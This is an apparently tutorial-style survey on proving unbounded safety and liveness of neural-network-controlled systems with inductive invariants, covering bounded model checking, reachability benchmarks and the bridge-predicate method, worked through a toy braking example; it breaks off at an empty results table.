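# Inferring invariants to prove unbounded safety and liveness of neural-network-controlled systems

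## Closed loops, safety, liveness and invariants

A neural-network-controlled system is a closed loop. A neural network reads the current state of a machine or process and computes an action, the environment (control engineers say "plant") produces the next state, and the network reads that state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power system regulation among the uses of such controllers. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) studies Aurora, a neural network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. Verifying such a system means proving that it behaves correctly in every run that the model of the system allows, including runs nobody has simulated.

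Feedback makes these systems hard to verify. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a controller can look sound at each step and still violate safety through small errors that add up over a long run. There is also usually no natural last step. A cruise control, for example, has to be safe however long the trip is. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that many existing guarantees cover seconds rather than minutes or hours. The standard way to cover runs of any length is to use an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the loop can reach.

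### The network and the loop around it

A feed-forward neural network is a function made of layers. In the notation of Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, layer i takes the vector z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ from the layer before it and computes

z⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(W⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾),

where training has fixed the weight matrix W and the bias vector b, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In a toy network that Amir and colleagues work through, the input (1, 3) gives (18, −3) after the first weighted sum, ReLU turns that into (18, 0), and the output is 54.

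An even smaller network is enough to illustrate most of what follows. It has two ReLU neurons, reads a speed v (a whole number, never negative) and outputs a change of speed

a = ReLU(v − 1) − ReLU(v).

If v is at least 1, both neurons are on the linear part of the function and a = (v − 1) − v = −1. If v = 0, both output zero and a = 0. The network therefore slows the vehicle by one unit per step until it stops.

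Zhou and Tripakis define a neural-network-controlled system with an initial condition and two relations. The condition, Init, specifies the possible initial states. The network relation is the equation a = f(s), where s is the state, a is the action and f is the function that the network computes. The environment relation specifies which next states s′ can follow from s and a. Together, the two relations give the transition relation, Next, which is the set of all pairs (s, s′) that the loop allows. The action is not part of the state because s already determines it. The environment relation may allow several next states for the same s and a, so it can model wind, other drivers or competing Internet traffic. Zhou and Tripakis assume that at least one next state always exists, so every run is infinite. If the environment is deterministic, the loop reduces to a single map, which Li and colleagues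 write as x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)), where π is the network and f is now the plant.

The modeller chooses what the state includes. Amir and colleagues define Aurora's state as a sliding window of statistics on packet loss and delay after the most recent rate changes. Each step adds a new vector of statistics and drops the oldest. They let every state be an initial state, reasoning that a congestion controller should recover from any state.

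For the braking network, the state is a pair (d, v), where the integer d is the distance to an obstacle and v is the speed. One step changes them to

d′ = d − v and v′ = v + a.

At each step, the vehicle first covers the distance v and then slows down. Let the initial state be (10, 4), and call a state safe if d ≥ 0. The run is (10, 4), (6, 3), (3, 2), (1, 1), (0, 0), and the state then stays at (0, 0) forever. The vehicle travels 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 units and stops at the obstacle.

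### What a neural network verifier decides

A neural network verifier determines, or at least bounds, what a network can output for a given set of inputs. Given a network N, a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output, the verifier checks whether some input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). By convention, Q is the *negation* of the behaviour the user wants, so the answer SAT (satisfiable) comes with a concrete counterexample, while UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that the wanted behaviour holds for every input that satisfies P.

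Suppose we want to prove that the braking network always brakes at full strength. With the precondition v ≥ 0 and the postcondition a > −1, the answer is SAT, and v = 0 is a counterexample because a standing vehicle does not brake. Strengthening the precondition to v ≥ 1, without changing the network, makes the answer UNSAT, which proves the claim under that precondition.

The field's annual competition uses the same convention. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each specification describes a counterexample, and a tool proves a property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable. Every problem has a time limit, so the outcome can also be "unknown", which scores zero. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150.

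An UNSAT result applies to a mathematical function, which may differ slightly from the running program. Networks normally run in finite-precision floating-point arithmetic, while solvers often treat them as functions on the real numbers. The first version of VNN-LIB, the common query language, gave users no way to specify which they meant. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds number types for this purpose and lets one query contain several networks or several applications of the same network.

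Even so, a basic query concerns a single evaluation of the network. The two queries above include neither the distance d nor the next state. Marzari and colleagues call checking such queries step-wise verification and judge it the most mature part of the field, but it cannot by itself prove anything about the closed loop.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of properties one may want to prove about a program. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Amir and colleagues give an example of each for Aurora. The safety property is that Aurora never advises a lower sending rate while it observes excellent network conditions, with no packet loss and delays close to the minimum. The liveness property is that Aurora eventually raises the rate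 if those conditions persist.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the loose distinction between "something bad" and "something good" exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences.

- A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning, whatever has happened in it, has some continuation that satisfies the property.

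In the braking example, "d ≥ 0 at every step" is a safety property. Once a run reaches a state with d = −1, no later step can undo the collision. "The vehicle eventually stops" is a liveness property. Only an infinite run in which v never reaches 0 violates it, since a vehicle still rolling after a thousand steps might stop at the next one.

"The vehicle stops within ten steps" is a safety property, even though it sounds like a demand for something good, because ten steps without a stop are enough to violate it. Many requirements mix the two kinds. For example, "the vehicle stops, and never hits the obstacle" has a liveness part and a safety part. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a proof method for each kind is in principle enough for all properties. Safety proofs use invariants, and liveness proofs also need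 a measure of progress, such as a ranking function, which is a quantity that falls at each step and cannot fall forever (the speed v works here).

Invariants describe single states, but Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, notes that with extra variables they can also express safety properties that concern a whole stretch of a run. To express "stops within ten steps", for example, one adds a counter c that starts at 0 and goes up by one each step, and checks whether "c < 10 or v = 0" holds in every reachable state.

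### Three conditions, and why one step is enough

A state is reachable if some run that starts in Init passes through it. An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. Zhou and Tripakis give the example of a counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and then returns to 0, for which both "s ≥ 0" and "0 ≤ s ≤ 3" are invariants. Checking an invariant directly from the definition requires knowing all the reachable states, which are unknown for most systems.

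The way round this is to look for an *inductive* invariant. Write Inv for the proposed condition and Inv′ for the same condition on the next state. Three implications have to hold:

1. Init ⟹ Inv. Every initial state satisfies the condition.
2. Inv ∧ Next ⟹ Inv′. Every transition that starts inside the condition ends inside it.
3. Inv ⟹ Safe. No state that satisfies the condition is bad.

The usual names for the first two are initiation and consecution. A proposed condition that has not yet passed the checks is a candidate.

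Together the three conditions prove safety for all time by induction. Take any run s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on. The state s₀ lies in Init, so by initiation it satisfies Inv. Suppose s_t satisfies Inv for some t. The pair (s_t, s_{t+1}) is a transition of the system, so by consecution s_{t+1} also satisfies Inv. Hence every state of the run satisfies Inv, and since Inv implies Safe, every state is safe. Each condition involves only one state or one transition and does not depend on t, so checking the three conditions once proves safety for runs of any length. A bounded search has to be repeated for every additional step, so it never covers all runs.

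The drawback is that consecution requires every step from a state that satisfies Inv to preserve Inv, even if no run ever visits that state. Lamport makes this requirement part of the definition in the retrospective.

### True but not inductive

A condition can therefore be an invariant and still fail the test. *Inferring Loop Invariants using Postconditions* (2009) gives a one-line example. A program sets x to 1 and then repeatedly replaces x with −x. The value alternates between 1 and −1, so "x ≥ −1" is always true. It is not inductive, though, because x = 5 satisfies the condition and the next value, −5, does not. This counts as a failure even though the program never reaches 5.

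Bradley, in *Understanding IC3*, shows how to repair such a failure. Two variables start at x = 1 and y = 1, and each step replaces x with x + 1 and y with y + x. The property y ≥ 1 always holds, but it fails consecution because from x = −1, y = 1 the next y is 0. Such a transition, from inside the candidate to outside it, is a counterexample to induction. It shows that the candidate leaves out a fact on which the claim depends, in this case that x is never negative, but it does not refute the claim. The stronger condition "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1" passes all the checks.

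The braking system behaves in the same way. Safe, the condition d ≥ 0, holds in all five reachable states, so it is an invariant. But the state (1, 2) also satisfies d ≥ 0, and one step from there gives d′ = 1 − 2 = −1. A vehicle one unit from the obstacle at speed 2 will hit it, however hard the network brakes. No run from (10, 4) passes through (1, 2), so the controller needs no change, but the candidate must also constrain speed.

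The missing fact is the stopping distance. At speed v the vehicle will still cover v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 units before it stands still. This suggests the candidate

Inv: v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v(v + 1)/2.

Initiation holds because 4 · 5/2 = 10 and the vehicle starts at distance 10. Inv implies Safe because v(v + 1)/2 is never negative when v ≥ 0. Consecution has two cases, one for each action the network can take.

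*Case v = 0.* The network outputs 0, so v′ = 0 and d′ = d. The state does not change, so Inv still holds.

*Case v ≥ 1.* The network outputs −1, so v′ = v − 1, which is at least 0, and d′ = d − v. From d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 it follows that

d′ ≥ v(v + 1)/2 − v = v(v − 1)/2 = v′(v′ + 1)/2,

which is Inv for the next state.

This completes the proof that the vehicle never hits the obstacle when it starts from (10, 4). The last two conditions do not involve Init, so the proof also holds for any other set of initial states that satisfy Inv.

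Each of the three conditions rules out candidates that the other two allow. A few other candidates for the same system show this, all with v a whole number and v ≥ 0.

| Candidate | Init ⟹ Inv | Every step preserves it | Inv ⟹ Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| v ≥ 0 alone | yes | yes | no: d can be anything |
| d ≥ 0 | yes | no: (1, 2) leads to (−1, 1) | yes |
| d ≥ v² | no: 10 < 16 | yes | yes |
| d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 | yes | yes | yes |
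| the five reachable states | yes | yes | yes |

The last two rows are the extremes. The set of reachable states is the smallest inductive invariant of any system. The set d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 is the largest that could prove this vehicle safe, because the vehicle collides from any state outside it. Any inductive invariant that proves the vehicle safe must lie between these two sets. The larger set has a short formula here, but in a system with a large network, there may be no short formula for either.

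The proof also depends on v being a whole number. If v = 0.5 and d = 0.375, the inequality holds with equality, but the network outputs −0.5, the vehicle moves 0.5 units, and d′ = −0.125. A solver that treats speeds as real numbers would correctly report this as a counterexample to induction, so the check has to restrict speeds to whole numbers.

### Loop invariants and invariants over states

Programmers knew about inductive invariants long before anyone put a neural network in a control loop. In *Loop invariants*, Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012) define a loop invariant as a property that the loop's initialisation makes true and every execution of the loop body preserves. A neural-network-controlled system can be written as such a loop. The program sets s to some initial state, then repeatedly computes a = f(s) and replaces s with a next state that the environment allows, without end. The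 loop body is one control cycle, and the loop invariant is a condition on s that holds at the start of each cycle. For the braking vehicle, it is again d ≥ v(v + 1)/2.

An ordinary loop's invariant helps show that the result is right when the loop finishes, but a control loop has no final result, so its invariant must guarantee safety on every iteration.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses this form for its first example, a deliberately simplified car. The car's position p starts positive and must stay positive. At least once every T seconds, the controller picks a velocity v, and it may pick any v for which p + Tv > 0. The car then moves at that velocity for at most T seconds before the loop repeats. The loop invariant is "T > 0 and p > 0". Each cycle preserves it because, at any time t from 0 to T, the position p + tv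 lies between p and p + Tv, which are both positive. The position therefore also stays positive between the controller's decisions.

Larger programs have many points where one may want to state a condition, and Robert Floyd's 1967 method attached a separate formula to each arrow of a program's flowchart. Lamport observed that these formulas form a single inductive invariant once the state includes a variable for the current position in the flowchart. Under this invariant, if control is at arrow 1, the first formula holds, if it is at arrow 2, the second holds, and so on. The same approach suits a controller that switches between modes such as cruising and braking, if the state includes the mode.

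Control theorists use the word "invariant" a little differently. Furia and colleagues give the definition from the study of dynamical systems, where an invariant is a region that no trajectory leaves once it is inside. This definition requires consecution but does not refer to initial states. In this sense, d ≥ 0 is not an invariant of the braking system, although it holds in every state the vehicle reaches from (10, 4).

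## What a search of k steps can and cannot show

In bounded model checking, the user picks a number k, and a solver searches for a run that reaches a bad state within k steps of an initial state. This requires no insight like the one about stopping distance that the braking vehicle's safety proof depended on. Biere, Clarke and colleagues introduced the method in 1999 for systems with finitely many states, such as digital circuits, and it carries over to neural networks with little change.

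### Unrolling the loop

A run of k steps visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_k and calls the network k times. Write Env(s, a, s′) for the environment relation. The solver receives one formula with three parts:

- Init(s₀), so the run starts in an initial state.
- a_i = f(s_i) ∧ Env(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}) for every i from 0 to k − 1, so each step is one the loop allows.
- ¬Safe(s₀) ∨ ¬Safe(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬Safe(s_k), so at least one state is bad.

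The second part contains k copies of the network, all with the same weights. The environment relation joins them, because the state it allows after action a_i is the input of the next copy.

If the answer is SAT, the solver also returns values for all the variables, which describe a complete run from an initial state to a bad one. If the answer is UNSAT, no run violates the property within k steps, but a run could still violate it at step k + 1.

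Both readings assume an exact environment relation, which is often too complicated to write down. In that case, *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) uses a relation that allows every real next state and some impossible ones. UNSAT still rules out every real violation within k steps, but a counterexample may contain a step that cannot happen in practice.

If the braking vehicle instead starts one unit closer to the obstacle, at (9, 4), its run is (9, 4), (5, 3), (2, 2), (0, 1), (−1, 0). The search returns UNSAT with k = 3, although the vehicle is by then touching the obstacle and still moving, and returns SAT only with k = 4. Checking the invariant d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 reveals the collision without any unrolling, because the starting state violates it (9 is less than 10) and every state that violates it leads to a collision.

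A simulation would have found this collision too, because there is only one initial state and one possible run. The solver is useful when Init contains many states or the environment has choices, because a single query covers all the combinations.

The same unrolling can refute a liveness property. The solver looks for a run in which no state is good and the last state equals an earlier one. The system could repeat that loop forever, so the finite run describes an infinite violation. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that this search misses infinite violations that never repeat a state, however large k is.

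### Why the cost grows with k

Each ReLU neuron has two cases, so a network of n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. A search of k steps uses k copies of the network, which raises the worst case to 2^(kn). Eliyahu and colleagues list 48 neurons for the congestion controller Aurora, so eight steps involve 384 neurons. Solvers discard most combinations without examining them, but the number that remains can still grow very quickly.

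*BernBRS* (2026) merges 20 steps of a simulated closed loop, with the plant linearised along a recorded path, into one network. Each step contributes 2 activation layers, so the merged network has 40, with 3,360 units and 17 inputs.

Users usually start with a small k and raise it until a bug appears, the problem becomes intractable, or k reaches a known upper bound (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003, *Bounded Model Checking*). For the circuits of that time, bounded model checking outperformed the main alternative up to about 60 to 80 cycles.

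### Pushing sets of states forward

Finite-horizon reachability tracks all possible runs at once rather than searching for one bad run. For each step up to a fixed horizon, a tool computes a set that contains every state the loop can be in after that step. If none of these sets contains a bad state, the system is safe up to the horizon. Li and colleagues show the basic operation with a neural network verifier, which takes a box of current states and returns a box that contains all possible next states.

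The computed sets are over-approximations, so they may contain states that no run visits. If a set contains a bad state, the result is inconclusive, and proving a violation requires a concrete run.

Some of the excess comes from the network. Suppose the braking vehicle's speed v lies between 3 and 4, and a tool calculates with plain intervals. The first neuron, ReLU(v − 1), lies in [2, 3] and the second, ReLU(v), in [3, 4]. Subtracting the intervals gives an action between −2 and 0, although the true action is −1, because the subtraction ignores that both neurons take the same v as input. The next speed then appears to lie in [1, 4], and the one after that in [−3, 6]. The width grows from 1 to 3 to 9, while the true range stays one unit wide.

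Linear bounds avoid this particular loss. A tool that records the neurons as v − 1 and v, rather than as two intervals, can subtract them and get −1.

More error enters between steps. If the vehicle can start at either (10, 4) or (6, 3), both of which are safe, the smallest box containing both starts is d ∈ [6, 10], v ∈ [3, 4]. This box also contains (6, 4), from which the vehicle collides. Even with the action known to be exactly −1, the box for d becomes [2, 7] after one step and [−1, 5] after two. The tool cannot prove safety because the box loses the information that the vehicle has the higher starting speed only when it starts farther away.

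Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call this box-by-box calculation concrete reachability. Their symbolic alternative expresses the state at each step through linear bounds in the *initial* state and the disturbances, which preserves relations between variables and between steps. It takes more computation because every bound has to go back through the whole unrolled loop. Besides losing relations between variables, boxes fit badly around a set that rotates, as when a vehicle turns. Each new box then adds some empty corners, which is known as wrapping error.

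Each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so the excess compounds. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) represents a set by a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the remaining error, but the error can still accumulate over long horizons. A tool can also reduce the excess by splitting the initial set into small pieces and analysing each one separately, but the number of pieces multiplies with every variable it splits.

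### How large k would have to be

No fixed k is large enough for every start of the braking vehicle. Suppose it starts at speed V and distance V(V + 1)/2 − 1, one unit short of its stopping distance. After V − 1 steps it is at d = 0 with speed 1, and step V takes it to d = −1. The start (9, 4) is the case V = 4. With V = 100, the vehicle starts 5,049 units away and reaches d = −1 only at step 100, so a search to k = 99 finds nothing wrong.

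For some systems, there is a k such that if no run of up to k steps violates the property, no run of any length does. *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2005) calls any such k a completeness threshold. The smallest threshold is 0 if the property holds and the length of the shortest counterexample otherwise, so finding it is at least as hard as deciding whether the property holds.

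One can hope to compute a larger threshold that depends only on which states lead to which. Every reachable state has a shortest path from the initial states, and the length of the longest of these paths is called the initialised diameter. A search of that many steps is enough for safety because it finds any reachable bad state. For a property of the form "something good eventually happens", the threshold is the initialised recurrence diameter, which is the length of the longest run that starts in an initial state and repeats no state.

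A system with finitely many states always has both numbers, but they can be very large. Biere and colleagues give the example of an n-bit counter, which needs only about n components but has 2ⁿ states. If the braking vehicle stores its speed as a 16-bit whole number, it stops within 65,535 steps and its state never changes again. So k = 65,535 is a valid threshold, but the formula would contain 65,535 copies of the network.

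Finding the threshold is also hard. According to *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024), existing methods for finding a circuit's reachability diameter essentially have to compute the set of all reachable states. With that set, one can check for bad states directly and no longer needs the threshold. A solver can compute the recurrence diameter instead, but this can be exponentially larger than the diameter (*Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability*, 2021). K-induction can finish a proof at a smaller k, although Clarke and colleagues point out that in the worst case it has to go as far as the threshold.

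A system over the real numbers may have no finite diameter. For example, if a state starts at 1 and halves at every step, the value 2⁻ᵐ first appears at step m. No single k is therefore large enough to check every safety property of this system, even though the system is simple and stable. Many controllers similarly bring the state closer and closer to a target without ever reaching it.

Some special classes of systems have usable thresholds. *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) covers systems over the reals whose next state is computed using only maxima and sums. For the irreducible ones, it derives a threshold for a finite abstraction from two numbers that describe when the system's behaviour becomes periodic. The *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports diameters of only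 1 to 8 for synchronous distributed algorithms from the literature, so a bounded search proves those safe for all parameter values. Adding a neural network to the loop generally destroys the regular structure these results depend on.

### When a bounded result is enough

If every run must end within k steps, a search to depth k covers every run in full. For example, Pensieve is a neural network that picks the resolution of a streamed video, and its inputs include the number of chunks still to come, which falls by one at each step. If the video's length is known, the user can set k to the number of chunks.

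A bounded result is also enough when the requirement has a deadline, such as "the vehicle stops within ten steps". A planner can use short horizons repeatedly. Shen and Chou, for example, compute reachable sets for a robot's next few moves and then plan again. But each calculation covers only its own horizon and does not guarantee that a safe plan will exist when the robot next plans.

### What whiRL refuted and could not prove

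In 2021 Eliyahu and colleagues applied bounded model checking to three learned controllers for computer systems. Their tool, whiRL, builds the k copies of the network and passes the query to the verifier Marabou. Marabou could not handle the original activation function of Aurora, one of the three controllers, so the team retrained Aurora with ReLU neurons, and the results below are for that version. In whiRL, k is the number of states in the run, so k = 1 means a single evaluation of the network.

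| Requirement for Aurora | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Under excellent conditions, it eventually changes its rate | liveness | no violation for k ≤ 10 |
| Under excellent conditions, it eventually raises its rate | liveness | refuted at k = 2 |
| Under high packet loss with low delay, it lowers its rate | safety | refuted at k = 1 |
| Under persistent high loss with low delay, it eventually lowers its rate | liveness | no violation for k ≤ 8, timeout from k = 9 |

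In the counterexample to the second requirement, Aurora keeps lowering its rate on a perfect connection until it reaches the minimum, then stays there. The third requirement needed only one evaluation because every state counts as initial, so one evaluation finds a bad state if there is one.

Solving time grew quickly with k for the fourth requirement. The queries took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8. From k = 9 on, they reached the 24-hour limit. The requirement may well hold for all k, but these results cannot establish that, since a loop of nine or more states could still violate it.

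For Pensieve, whiRL checked videos of 12 to 36 seconds. At every length, it found a case where the network streams the whole video at the lowest resolution (apart from the first chunk, already downloaded) although the connection allows more. It found no case where the network stays at high resolution on a very poor connection. Because these videos end, the search rules out this second fault for the lengths checked, under the model's assumptions. The longest took roughly an hour to check, and a two-minute video would need k = 29. Eliyahu and colleagues named invariant inference as the way to avoid the bound.

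### Bounded tools in 2026

Newer tools can cover more steps, mostly by propagating sets of states forward. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four of these tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers. Every benchmark has a fixed horizon, and no network has more than a thousand neurons.

Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It unrolls the loop into one graph and bounds the outcome. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem in two, either by fixing whether a neuron is active or by cutting the range of a state variable at some step, even mid-run. It repeats this until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample. Older tools that encode the whole loop as an integer program are much slower. On the unicycle benchmark, they took 3,941 and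 16,348 seconds, while CLIPPER took 79.

The table lists the time of the fastest proof in the 2026 competition next to CLIPPER's time. These times can't be used to rank the tools, because the competition models the plant in continuous time and CLIPPER uses a discrete-time version. The competition column leaves out immrax, which assumes that the network reacts continuously rather than at fixed intervals.

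| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | Sasaki and colleagues | Akinwande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s, 50 steps | 0.5 s (JuliaReach) | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s, 30 steps | 3.2 s (CROWN-Reach) | 3.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s, 50 steps | 7.1 s (JuliaReach) | 79 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s, 30 steps | 135 s (CROWN-Reach) | 865 s |
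| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s, 30 steps | 2.3 s (CORA) | 106 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s, 50 steps | 33 s (CORA) | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s, 40 steps | not proved | inconclusive |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s, 500 steps | 227 s (CORA), smaller initial set | not run |

The spacecraft docking benchmark shows that over-approximation can prevent a proof. CORA's simulated runs look stable, but the set it computes "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove the property only after halving the range of initial velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the nonlinear safety condition, which no other benchmark has. For the cart-pole, they suspect the cause is the high frequency of control steps, since every step adds some over-approximation.

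Splitting the initial set helps but can take much longer. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds, about a hundred times as long as CORA. The controllers in the two navigation rows have the same architecture and differ only in how they were trained, so their results suggest that training matters as much as the choice of tool. Progress on the benchmarks has been slow. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them, but the other three tools were about as fast as before, and the set of solved problems hardly changed.

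Even within the horizon, a result depends on how the model treats time. The single-pendulum benchmark lasts one second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved its requirement for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. With continuous feedback, however, immrax found a violation, and the requirement also fails in the discrete-time version used by Akinwande and colleagues.

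## Checking a proposed invariant with the network in the loop

Every method for finding an inductive invariant needs a way to check consecution, the condition that each transition starting inside the candidate also ends inside it. Initiation and the condition that the candidate implies safety only compare sets of states, so they do not involve the network. With the two parts of the transition relation written out, consecution is

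Inv(s) ∧ a = f(s) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) ⟹ Inv(s′).

A solver searches for values of s, a and s′ that satisfy the left side and violate the right side. The formula contains one copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking uses k copies. But Zhou and Tripakis found that neither an SMT solver nor a network verifier could check the formula in practice, and in 2024 they presented a way to combine the two.

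### Why neither tool is enough

An SMT solver can take the formula as it stands, including an environment that allows several next states, but the formula becomes harder to solve as the network grows. Zhou and Tripakis gave the formula to Z3, a widely used SMT solver, for a simple navigation task. Z3 took 52 seconds for a network with two layers of 32 ReLU neurons and 20 minutes for two layers of 56. With 64 neurons per layer, it had not returned an answer after an hour.

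A network verifier can bound the outputs of much larger networks in a fraction of a second, but it also needs an encoding of the environment. In the navigation task, an object at horizontal position x moves to x′ = x + 0.1a. Zhou and Tripakis first tried to encode this equation in the query's constraints. That requires inequalities such as x + 0.1a ≤ 0.95, which combine a network input (x) with an output (a), and the verifiers of the time could not handle them. They then tried to append the environment to the network so that it would output the next state. This failed because the verifiers generally did not support adding a network's input to its output. A non-deterministic environment raises a further problem, since a network produces only one output for each input.

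### The bridge predicate

Zhou and Tripakis therefore divide the check between the tools. They introduce a condition on states and actions, called a bridge predicate, and replace consecution with two implications:

- **Network condition:** Inv(s) ∧ a = f(s) ⟹ Bridge(s, a).
- **Environment condition:** Bridge(s, a) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) ⟹ Inv(s′).

The network condition does not involve the next state, so a network verifier can check it, while an SMT solver suits the environment condition, which does not involve the network.

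This division is sound. If a state s is inside the candidate and a = f(s), the network condition gives Bridge(s, a). The environment condition then implies that any next state s′ is also inside the candidate.

It is also complete, meaning that a bridge exists for every inductive candidate, because "Inv(s) and a = f(s)" always works. But this choice turns the environment condition back into the original formula, with the whole network in it. A useful bridge must be much simpler than the network but still precise enough to keep the next state inside the candidate.

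The simplest bridge restricts only the network's outputs, but it can fail. Zhou and Tripakis show why with the counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and then returns to 0. A network now decides when to reset it. The environment sets the state s to 0 if the network's output a is at least 0, and adds 1 to s if a is negative. The network outputs −1 in states 0, 1 and 2, and 1 in state 3. The candidate 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is inductive.

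The strongest bridge that mentions only the output is "a = 1 or a = −1", since both values occur. It permits the combination s = 3 and a = −1, which leads to s′ = 4. Any other bridge over outputs alone is weaker and permits this combination too. The bridge has to state which action goes with which state:

(0 ≤ s ≤ 2 and a = −1) or (s = 3 and a = 1).

With this bridge, both conditions hold.

### Building the bridge from pieces

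The counter's bridge pairs each part of the candidate with the outputs that occur there. Zhou and Tripakis build all their bridges in this form:

Bridge = (p₁ ∧ ψ₁) ∨ (p₂ ∧ ψ₂) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ ψₙ).

The candidate is the union of the pieces p₁, …, pₙ, and the network verifier guarantees that the network's output for every input in pᵢ satisfies the bound ψᵢ. The network condition therefore holds automatically. The environment condition becomes n small formulas, one per piece, which an SMT solver can check in parallel.

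An algorithm finds the pieces. It starts with the whole candidate as a single piece and repeats these steps until no pieces are left:

1. Take a piece p and use the network verifier to compute output bounds ψ for it.
2. Check with the SMT solver whether any transition from p, with an action allowed by ψ, leaves the candidate. If none does, add p ∧ ψ to the bridge.
3. Otherwise, check whether *every* such transition leaves the candidate. If so, stop and report that the candidate is not inductive.
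4. If some transitions leave and others stay, split p into smaller pieces and return them to the queue.

Splitting helps because a smaller piece usually has tighter output bounds and ties each action to a narrower range of states. For the braking vehicle, the candidate was v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v(v + 1)/2. Over the whole candidate, the network's output lies between −1 and 0. These bounds would allow the vehicle at (3, 2) to keep its speed and move to (1, 2), which is outside the candidate. After a split into v = 0 and v ≥ 1, the output is 0 on the first piece and −1 on the second, and both pieces pass the check. They correspond to the two cases of the proof by hand.

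### Disproving a candidate, and running forever

A transition found in step 2 does not refute the candidate, because ψ may include actions that the network never takes. Step 3 avoids this problem because if every action within the bounds leads outside, so does the action the network takes. Each piece contains at least one state, and each state has at least one successor, so a real counterexample to induction must exist.

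However, step 3 can miss failures that depend on the environment's choice. Suppose the environment can either leave a counter s unchanged or add 1 to it, and the candidate invariant is s ≤ 3. The candidate is not inductive, because s can go from 3 to 4. But the algorithm never reports this failure, because it checks for a state from which every transition violates the candidate, and s can always stay unchanged.

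The algorithm can also run forever on a candidate that *is* inductive. Consider the one-neuron network a = ReLU(1 − x), the environment x′ = x + a and the candidate 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. Every state in the candidate moves to exactly 1, so the candidate is inductive. On a piece from l to u, the best possible output bounds are 1 − u ≤ a ≤ 1 − l. The solver can combine x = u with a = 1 − l, which gives x′ = 1 + (u − l), outside the candidate. It can also combine x = l with a = 1 − u, which gives a next state inside, so the algorithm can neither prove nor refute the piece. Halving the piece's width halves the excess but never removes it. The bridge a = 1 − x would prove the candidate inductive immediately, but no finite collection of boxes can express it.

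Zhou and Tripakis acknowledge that termination is not guaranteed when there are infinitely many states. In their experiments, the algorithm always finished.

### The maze experiments

The navigation task is a two-dimensional maze in which the state is an object's position (x, y). The network outputs two numbers, a and b, and the environment moves the object to x′ = x + 0.1a and y′ = y + 0.1b. The relevant regions are all boxes:

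| Region | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Goal | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Candidate | 0.25 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
| Safe states | 0.22 to 0.98 | 0.54 to 0.98 |

The candidate contains the initial states and lies inside the safe region, so only consecution remains to be checked. Proving consecution shows that the object never leaves the safe region, but not that it ever reaches the goal.

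In a second version of the task, the environment multiplies each movement by a noise factor c, which can take any value from 0.5 to 1. Zhou and Tripakis trained nine networks for each version. They compared the bridge method, which used Z3 and the verifier AutoLIRPA, with giving the whole formula to Z3. Each run had a one-hour limit, and times are in seconds.

| Neurons | Z3 alone, no noise | Bridge, no noise | Z3 alone, noise | Bridge, noise |
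|---|---|---|---|---|
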